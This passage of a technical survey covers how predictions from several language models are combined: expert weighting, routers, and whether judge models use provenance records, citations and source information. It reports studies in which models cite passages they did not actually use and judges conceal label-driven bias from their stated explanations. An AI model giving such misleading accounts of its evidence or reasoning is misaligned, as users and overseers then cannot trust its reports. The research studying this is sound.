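Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. One expert with relevant data predicts 2 with variance 0.10, while 20 experts with almost no relevant data each predict 0 with variance 0.98.

| Method | Combined prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Weight by one over variance | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Cao and Fleet, with the βs scaled to sum to 1 | 1.96 | 0.12 |
| Prior correction with every β equal to 1 | 1.92 | 0.10 |
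| Deisenroth and Ng | 2.03 | 0.09 |

The first method lets the 20 uninformed experts outweigh the informed one, and its low variance makes the poor result look very reliable. The third method is exact if the experts' data are independent given the true value. Deisenroth and Ng's rule gives the informed expert slightly too much weight here because that expert's β is above 1.

In practice, the exact formula can do badly when each expert has little data. Deisenroth and Ng predicted flight delays using 5 million past flights divided among 32,768 experts. The typical error (the root mean square) was 55.3 minutes with every β equal to 1, 35.5 with their rule, and 37.3 with weighting by one over variance alone, so the extra weights helped only modestly. They assigned the flights to experts at random, so the experts' knowledge probably differed less than if each had covered, say, a different region.

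The method depends on the expert's model being right about which inputs are similar. Suppose an expert has data only from January, but its model treats January delays as a good guide to July. Its variance for July will be low and its β high, even if the two months have nothing in common. Once the model's settings are fixed, the variance doesn't depend on the training outcomes, so contradictory results would not raise it. Cao and Fleet acknowledge that a small reduction in uncertainty shows that an expert's data are irrelevant, but a large one does not guarantee a reliable prediction. In their tests, the weights worked well even when the variances were inaccurate.

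### Language models trained on separate data

Language models have no similarly simple formula for how far their training data reduced their uncertainty about a question. A rough substitute is to measure how close the question is to each model's training data. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, do this with a method called c-BTM. They sort a large collection of documents into clusters with similar vocabulary, then train a separate copy of a starting model on each cluster. To predict the next token, they average the copies' predictions with weights proportional to

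exp(−dⱼ²/T),

where dⱼ is the distance from the text so far to the center of cluster j, and T controls how sharply the weights favor the closest cluster. They usually set T to 0.1. Two experts at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.2 then get weights of 73% and 27%.

With the same training computation, the experts together always predicted new text better than a single model trained on everything. When Gururangan and colleagues assigned documents to clusters at random, the experts did worse than the single model, so the improvement came from matching the text to the training data, not just from averaging several models.

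Closeness worked less well for choosing a single expert. On six classification tasks, the closest expert alone averaged 65.4% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for a single model of the same size, and it did worse than that model on four of the six. All 16 experts together averaged 69.9%. Gururangan and colleagues also found that choosing experts by their performance on a few example questions worked better than choosing by closeness. A record of a model's performance can therefore add useful information even when researchers know exactly what the model was trained on.

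Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, join experts trained by organizations that can't share their data, such as hospitals and banks:

1. Every data owner receives the same public model, with 7 billion parameters.
2. Each owner adds an expert and trains it on private data alongside the public model, which stays fixed. The experts learn to work with the public model and so, indirectly, with one another.
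3. The owner turns a sample of its documents into lists of numbers that represent their content. The average of these lists is the starting point for the expert's entry in the router, and training then adjusts it.
4. Joining the experts requires only putting their router entries together. For each token, the router compares the entries with the model's internal representation of the text and uses the experts that match best.

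In the last step, the router also subtracts a small amount from each private expert's score, because training compared each expert only with the public model, not with the other experts.

Shi and colleagues first tested this with the public model and experts on mathematics, educational text and code. The table shows average scores over 24 tasks.

| Method | All tasks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
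| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 42.5 | 50.4 |
| A language model (OLMo) reads the question and picks an expert | 40.8 | 41.5 |
| Experts weighted by how probable they find the question | 43.4 | 21.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 |

On mathematics, one of the models could solve about half of the problems, but weighting the models by the probability each assigned to the question's text gave a score of only 21.2. That probability is a confidence-like signal, and it is apparently a poor guide to whether a model can answer the question.

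But FlexOlmo's advantage does not come mainly from the router. Without the training that teaches experts to work with the public model, its average fell to 38.8. In a version without the subtraction for private experts, starting the router from random values instead of the owners' documents lowered the average by only 1.4 points. With all seven private datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for weighting experts by the probability of the question. Part of its lead over the weighting method may come from using four experts at a time instead of two.

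FlexOlmo also provides limited provenance. An owner can withdraw a dataset by removing the expert trained on it, and the remaining model then contains nothing learned from that data. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks. With all the experts in place, however, several contribute at every layer, so users can't tell which dataset an answer came from.

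*Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (2026) measures how much a router loses by misjudging which training data a question resembles. The researchers trained one expert on each of several benchmarks and tried four ways of choosing among them:

| How the router chose an expert | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|
| Closest average of the training data | 0.038 |
| A classifier that guesses the benchmark | 0.064 |
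| The true benchmark | 0.086 |
| The best expert for each question, in hindsight | 0.093 |

Routing each question by the benchmark it came from gave more than 90% of the possible improvement, while routing by closeness gave about 40%. This is good evidence for using a question's source when it is known. But experts trained on data divided by a different method gave a larger gain, 0.118, so good routing could not make up for weaker experts. The comparison used only one split of the data into training and test questions.

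### Routers for existing models

Most routers choose among already trained models whose developers disclose little about the training data. Kanoulas and colleagues add that a model trained on relevant material may still answer badly, and that its expertise can go out of date. A router might still rank a medical model trained on data from 2022 as an expert when someone asks about a treatment discovered in 2024. Routers therefore tend to rely on confidence or past accuracy.

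*LENS* (Guo, 2025) corrects each model's confidence, then selects the most confident model. A small predictor for each model takes the probabilities of the answer options at every layer and estimates the chance that the model is right. The method got an average of 58.3% right across six sets of questions, compared with 56.5% for a majority vote and 55.5% for choosing the highest uncorrected probability. The models were old, with about 7 billion parameters each, and each set had only 250 test questions, so some of the gains could be luck. The method also needed another 250 questions with known answers from each set, so it depends on past accuracy as well as confidence.

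It also has to run every model. *ScoutRoute* (2026) proposes running only one small "scout" model and using its confidence and internal state to predict which larger model will answer correctly. The scout's confidence may show that a question is difficult, but it contains no direct information about what the other models have learned.

The simplest router based on past accuracy finds the k earlier questions most similar to the new one and chooses the model that did best on them. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) reports that this nearest-neighbor method matched or beat more complex routers and was 13 to 14 times faster. When the new questions differed from the earlier ones, the nearest-neighbor method's score fell by 2.6 points, compared with 6.7 for complex methods. A large distance to even the closest earlier questions can also serve as a warning, like the high variance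 of a Gaussian process without nearby data. Here, though, the missing data are about the models' performance, not the subject of the question.

Larger comparisons in 2026 gave similar results. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested ten routing methods with 33 models and 21 datasets. Most performed about equally well, and several, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best routers in that comparison were a few points more accurate than the best single model, while always choosing a model with the right answer would have added about 20 points more. *The Routing Plateau* (2026), which evaluated 21 routers on five benchmarks, attributes much of this gap to routers failing to learn which model will be right on a particular question.

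*Breaking the Tie* (2026) found that adding weak models could reduce a router's accuracy. A router can avoid the earlier problem of one overconfident model winning the selection, but it can still send questions to the wrong model.

None of these studies compares confidence, past accuracy and training data using the same models and questions. Past accuracy on similar questions is probably the best-supported basis for routing now, because simple versions of it work about as well as more complicated methods. Training data seem most useful when the developer controls training and can build expert models around the data. Neither approach can detect which model has the latest company filing for a particular question.

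### Questions that every model gets wrong

A perfect router would still be wrong whenever all the models are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses β for the share of such questions (a different quantity from the weights above). No router, vote or other rule that returns one of the models' answers can be right more often than 1 − β. The most it can gain over the best single model is

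P(best single model is wrong) − β.

Chen measured these limits on three sets of questions:

| Questions | Models | Best single model | Upper limit | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 of 130 |

The limit of 100% on the science questions is misleading because, if 52 models guessed at random among four options, the probability that all of them would be wrong on a given question is less than one in a million. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked the models to write their own answers, all the models were wrong on the same 10 (12.7%), compared with none in the multiple-choice version. Some of the apparent room for improvement on multiple-choice tests therefore comes from lucky guesses.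 The limits on the other two sets are also uncertain because they depend on so few questions, some of which may have faulty answer keys.

Developers often measure how strongly the errors of pairs of models are correlated, but these correlations aren't enough to determine β. Suppose there are four equally common types of question, and three models each answer half of the questions correctly. In one case, all three models are right on the first type, and a different pair fails on each of the other three. In the second case, all three fail on the first type, and a different single model fails on each of the others. Any two models fail together on a quarter of the questions in both cases, so the correlations are identical. But a perfect router would be right every time in the first case and only 75% of the time in the second. On MATH-500, estimates based on pairwise correlations put the share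 of questions that all 67 models would fail at about 2%, but the actual share was 5.2%.

Routers also fell far short of a perfect router in Chen's tests. On a mixture of four benchmarks, the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect router would have been right 96.7% of the time. A trained router scored 90.6% on held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. When Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, it picked the best overall model every time. The tests were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from routing. Chen attributes the routers' results to how little the text of a question reveals about which leading model will be right when they disagree.

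When models get the same question wrong, one response is to add models with different abilities. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a small and a large model choose the same wrong option, so sending the question to the larger model costs more without fixing the answer. It recommends adding specialized models and telling users when no model is confident, but users would get no warning if the models were confidently wrong.

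A system can also combine the evidence instead of selecting an answer, as in the connector example. Chen's limit does not apply to such a system, because it can produce an answer none of the models gave.

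## What provenance records show and whether judge models use them

To find out which model has the latest company filing, a system needs a record of what each model received. A judge, which in many systems is another language model, then has to use that record properly. The record may be false or incomplete, and the judge may read it correctly but still ignore it when choosing an answer.

### Three kinds of record

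The simplest record is the model's own account of its evidence, such as a statement that it has read a filing. A citation also comes from the model, but it names a document or passage that someone else can check. The software that runs the model produces a system log, which records each search, retrieved document and tool call as it happens.

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review 71 works on such records and rate an agent's own reports as the weakest kind. They put a model's stated reasoning in the same class, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on stored information it never mentions. Logs are more reliable, but while a log can show that a document entered a model's input, it doesn't establish that the document supports the answer or influenced it. Checking for support requires reading both the document and the answer, and checking for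 influence usually requires changing the evidence and running the model again, as in the test with blurred images.

A log is therefore direct evidence for only the first of the four provenance questions, what the source had access to. When two logs list the same document, they also help show whether the sources have shared roots.

### Citations that models add afterwards

A model can answer from memory and then find a document that fits to cite. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the model used the document to produce the claim. The answer can be identical either way, so a reader can't tell from the text whether a citation is faithful.

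In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model's citations change. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one passage after each sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which now contained the four copied words.

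The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9% on a set about other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. The test would probably have detected a difference of 7 points, so this kind of training might have a small effect on citations but not a large one.

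The test measures how easily a citation moves, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, so Khan and Bhuyan go a little too far when they describe the result as about one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions. A model that used the Ledger article the first time could still pick the passage with matching words the second time. And when a citation stays in place, the model may still have answered from memory and added the citation afterward.

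If a judge reads the cited passage and finds that it supports the answer, the judge has evidence for the answer even if the source never used the passage. Unfaithful citations are a bigger problem when the rule is to trust whichever source cites the best document, without reading the document.

### Verifiable provenance

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose a test that a cited passage can pass or fail. Let L(T, Q) be a model's answer to question Q when it reads the full text T. A passage P, made up of sentences from T, is verifiable provenance if

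L(P, Q) is equivalent to L(T, Q).

The same model must give the same answer from the passage alone as it gives from the full document. The passage is minimal if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer. For example, journalists using a database of police records need the names of officers who used force. If the model gives the same name from a few sentences, a journalist can check those sentences instead of a 35-page document.

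Models are not very good at finding such passages themselves. When Lin and colleagues asked them to list the sentences behind an answer, those sentences were enough to reproduce the answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Newer models may do better. A program can guarantee a working passage by testing candidates on the model. The obvious method, removing one sentence at a time, took more than two hours on documents of about 9,000 tokens and cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question. Lin and colleagues' system, BLIP, first finds a fairly small passage that works and then trims it, which costs about as much as asking the original question.

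A passage that reproduces the answer is sufficient for it, but the model may not have relied on that passage originally. For example, if a document states the same fact twice, either sentence will pass the test. If the model already knows the answer, almost any passage will pass, so it helps to also ask the question with no document. The test also can't detect a false document, since a passage with an error will reproduce the error.

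### When documents make answers worse

Selection by access can fail because a source with more material on a question does not always give a better answer. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 406 claims about interactions between molecules, using expert databases to determine which claims were right. The model agreed with the experts on about 55% of the claims from memory, 52% after reading five retrieved abstracts, and 60% after reading a single reference abstract from the experts.

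Errors rose by more than the small drop suggests. On the 305 claims from one of the databases, the model was right on 53% from memory, wrong on 22%, and uncertain about 25%. With five abstracts, it was right on 48%, wrong on 40%, and uncertain about 12%. So the abstracts mostly replaced uncertain answers with wrong ones. Ai, Wu and colleagues explain that the model often treated a lack of support in the abstracts as evidence against the claim.

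A rule that always prefers the source with documents would have chosen the worse answers here. The problem was the quality of the search rather than access to documents. An agent that could keep searching was right on 70% of the same 305 claims. A system that also stored each relevant fact outside the model's input, with its source and whether it supported the claim, was right on 78%. A reader cannot tell from a log that lists five abstracts whether any of them bears on the question.

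### Documents with an unrecorded common origin

Bara's warning that separate documents may share an unrecorded origin applies to news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy from another outlet in the same sample. In a check of 150 matched pairs, 52 were pairs of articles copied from the same news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 22 were other licensed content. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

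The true share of dependent articles is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection and the method missed reworded copies. The method detected 92% of reprints that the researchers had shortened and edited, but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models. A second method, which checks how many names in a report are new, detected most of these rewrites but only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source as another article.

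Even imperfect methods can help a judge. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of about 15,000 real articles and used both methods to show the judge only one report from each group of copies. Without this filter, phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted between 57% and 67% of false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the reports were plain copies and 14% when they were rewrites, but still accepted 34% when the rewrites included invented details. The filter also lowered phi4's acceptance of true claims by 2.4 points. It can't detect sources that agree on a false claim without copying one another.

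### False and incomplete records

A source that gains from appearing well informed may misstate what it read. If the system does the retrieval itself, it can compare the source's account with its own log. If an outside agent does the retrieval, the log may come from the company that runs the agent. Wang and colleagues found few reports of logs protected against tampering. Such protection would reveal later changes, but not entries that were false from the start. A judge can rely less on the log by checking quotations against the document, as in the debates over a hidden text, or by asking the question again with only the quoted passage.

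An incomplete record can mislead a judge even when every entry in it is true. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to find answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, but no statement that one replaced the other. In some tests they also saw a line from a record of replacements, from which the researchers had deleted half of the 48 entries. Where an entry was missing, the line described the old standard as still in force.

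| Judge | Faults found from the texts alone, out of 24 | Faults found with the incomplete record, out of the same 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

For these 24 faults, an incomplete record was worse than no record. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Warning the judges that the record might omit replacements restored most of the lost detections for every judge except Gemma. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

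### Evidence from training

Even a complete log of documents leaves out what a model learned in training. According to Lin and colleagues, methods for tracing an answer to training data need access to that data, which developers of closed models do not provide and developers of open models often withhold. So a source with no documents in its log may still have good evidence, as Claude did when it judged the molecular claims from memory.

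This objection is much weaker for recent or private facts. A model can't have learned a company's latest filing in training if the filing came out later. For older facts, one can test whether the documents mattered by asking the model the same question without them. If the answer changes, they did. If the answer stays the same, the documents may have added nothing, and the answer may come from a web page that several other models also learned from.

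### Whether models act on a source's record

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested whether 13 models act on a record that is complete, correct and shown to them. In its fictional scenarios, two sources disagree about something simple, such as whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. Earlier checks confirmed 7 of 8 reports from one source and 4 of 8 from the other. A second version swaps only these records. In separate requests, the models identified the source with the better record and chose the answer with more support.

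With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time provides no evidence, so a judge should normally choose the better source's answer. Swapping the records should then reverse the choice, a change of 100 percentage points. A change of zero is hard to justify, but a change somewhat below 100 points could be reasonable because Zhang and colleagues do not mark either answer as correct, and each scenario also contains an earlier trusted record that might favor one of them.

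The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which two people reported the same thing, based on either one original observation or two.

| Model | Identified the better record | Change when the records were swapped | Change when two reports had separate roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 20 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 75 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 27 points |
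| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 35 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 42 points |

Eight of the 13 models identified the better record at least 98% of the time, and the other five were all small. A model's ability to identify the better source is therefore a very weak predictor of whether it will side with that source.

Models also differed in which information they used. GPT-5.4 largely ignored past records but handled shared roots almost perfectly. A separate observation changed its choices by 75 points, while repeating a report changed them by 3 points and having a second person pass on the same observation changed them by 1 point. GPT-6 Sol always followed the better record, but repeating a report changed its choices by 23 points.

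The effect of independence depended on what else the scenario contained. In a design that varied past records, the quality of the current evidence and whether that evidence had separate roots, separate roots changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. Past records had an effect of 94 points on GPT-6 Sol's choices in that design, so they had probably already determined nearly all of them.

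Many models also respond strongly to how recent the reported event is. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models followed recency more consistently than explicit information about reliability. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and the larger Qwen models did this, but Grok 4.3 did not. Attention to dates helps when the question is about the latest filing, but it could also lead a judge to prefer a recent reprint of an old story.

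Zhang and colleagues then gave three Qwen models the same facts in different forms, just before the final question. The table shows, in percentage points, how much swapping the records changed the models' choices.

| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The facts again, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
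| The facts again, organized by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organized facts and a weighting principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The principle tells the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence, whether the reports rest on independent evidence, and when the events happened. The model should not count repeated reports of the same evidence as independent support, or let the order of the text decide the answer. Adding the principle increased the effect of past records by 39.2 and 47.2 points in the two larger models. The smallest model still ignored past records, but the effect of independent evidence on its choices rose from 36 to 58 points.

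### Two papers about one trial

The same gap between recognizing a fact and using it appears in medicine. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave models an initial report on a clinical trial, then a later paper on either the same trial or a different one. In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The initial report came from the STRIVE trial, and the later paper came from either STRIVE or a separate trial, ARISE.

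In each of three cases with two papers on the same trial, GPT-5.5 correctly identified which paper was independent all 10 times it was asked directly. But when separately asked to evaluate the combined evidence, it marked the second paper on the same trial as independent confirmation all 15 times. It correctly handled exact repeats in all 45 control runs across nine cases, so the error was not a general inability to recognize repetition.

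Krishna and colleagues then gave the models identifiers for each study and told them to group papers by trial. In two further cases, GPT-5.5's errors fell from 4 out of 5 to none, and it still counted the independent trial. A small Qwen model and a small Gemma model made the error every time, even with the instruction. The study covers few medical questions, and repeated answers to one question are not separate tests. The models were also asked only whether the second paper was independent, so the results do not show how much the mistake would change a probability. A second paper on the same trial can still add useful details, such as longer-term results.

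### Source labels and repeated text

A judge may also favor sources for their reputation, without any information about what they saw or whether they have the relevant document. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, and attributed each fact to an invented source. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations.

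Repetition reversed the models' preference for governments. When two social media users gave the same fact in separate tables, or one user's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred that version to the government's. When a single table named both users, the models still preferred the government's version, so the repeated text mattered more than the number of people behind it. An instruction to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced this effect but usually did not remove it.

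Models' stated preferences also don't reliably predict their choices. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and source type, the model's stated preference was significantly opposite to its behavior. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges favored answers labeled "expert" over those labeled "human", and "human" over "LLM", but almost never mentioned these labels in their explanations, so reading the explanations would rarely reveal the bias.

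Notes about provenance can correct too little or too much. Metales and colleagues gave four judge models false claims about invented people, each supported by either one report or three identical copies from different outlets. In some tests, they added a note that the copies were reprints of one story, or a table that listed the same original source for each copy.

| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three copies and a note | Three copies and a table |
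|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 1% |

The figures are the shares of false claims that each judge accepted. The people were invented, so the judges could not tell false claims from true ones and accepted both at similar rates. An ideal judge would have the same figure in all four columns, because the copies add no evidence. The note hardly affected the two small models, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject claims that it would often have accepted from a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro did follow the note most consistently, as Metales and colleagues say, but it did not weigh the evidence correctly.

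Trust labels also work only partly. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a statement to each of 450 tasks, such as sending an email to the right person, and labeled its source trusted or untrusted. Switching the label changed 5.4% of the models' choices when the statement conflicted with the right answer and 1.7% when it supported it. These percentages are low partly because other evidence in the task determined the answer. In the models' token scores, a conflicting statement labeled untrusted still had about half the effect of one labeled trusted.

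An explicit policy about which sources could determine an answer reduced errors caused by conflicting untrusted statements from 14.9% to 9.5%. One of the five models accounted for two-thirds of the total improvement, and another did slightly worse with the policy.

### What to tell the judge and what to compute separately

A judge's instructions should restate, close to the question, the relevant facts about each source. For each answer, they should give the title and date of the material behind it, whether that material covers the question, how accurate the source has been on similar questions, and which other reports come from the same original source. They should also explain how to weigh these facts, since the larger Qwen models responded much more strongly when given a weighting principle. If only certain sources may settle a question, such as a company's own filing for its reported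 profits, the instructions should name them.

The instructions should also warn that the record may be incomplete and that a missing entry does not mean a document is current. When several reports trace back to the same source, the instructions should probably explain that further reports may add details but are not independent confirmation. A stricter rule that counts each source only once can discard useful evidence, as it did with the strongest models in the experiments by Shao and colleagues.

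A judge asked to list the evidence on both sides may still not use it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that gave one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence. Two open models had listed evidence against their own verdict in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 such cases, and the other judges had done so more often. A developer can better test whether a judge uses the evidence by swapping the sources' records, or replacing separate roots with a shared one, and seeing whether the judge's choice changes as it should. The developer needs to run this test on each model, because the same wording can work well on one and have no effect on another.

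Ordinary software can do several of these tasks more reliably than a judge model. It can calculate each source's past accuracy, which is safer than leaving the comparison to a model. GPT-5.4, for example, recognized two records of 7 out of 8 as equal only 4% of the time. Software can also match quotations, group papers by their trial registration numbers and remove detected copies. If the sources give probabilities and someone has measured how the sources' errors are related, a formula can combine the probabilities. The judge can then read the documents and decide whether they bear on the question and support the answer, which software can't easily do.

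Keeping the software's findings from the judge at first can also help. In the test by Shah and colleagues, a simple lookup would have found all 24 faults whose entries remained in the record, and Gemini found 23 of the other 24 from the texts alone, so running the two checks separately would have found 47 of the 48. Given the incomplete record, Gemini found only about 25. Separate checks would produce more false alarms about updated standards, but a person could review the cases where the lookup and the judge disagree.
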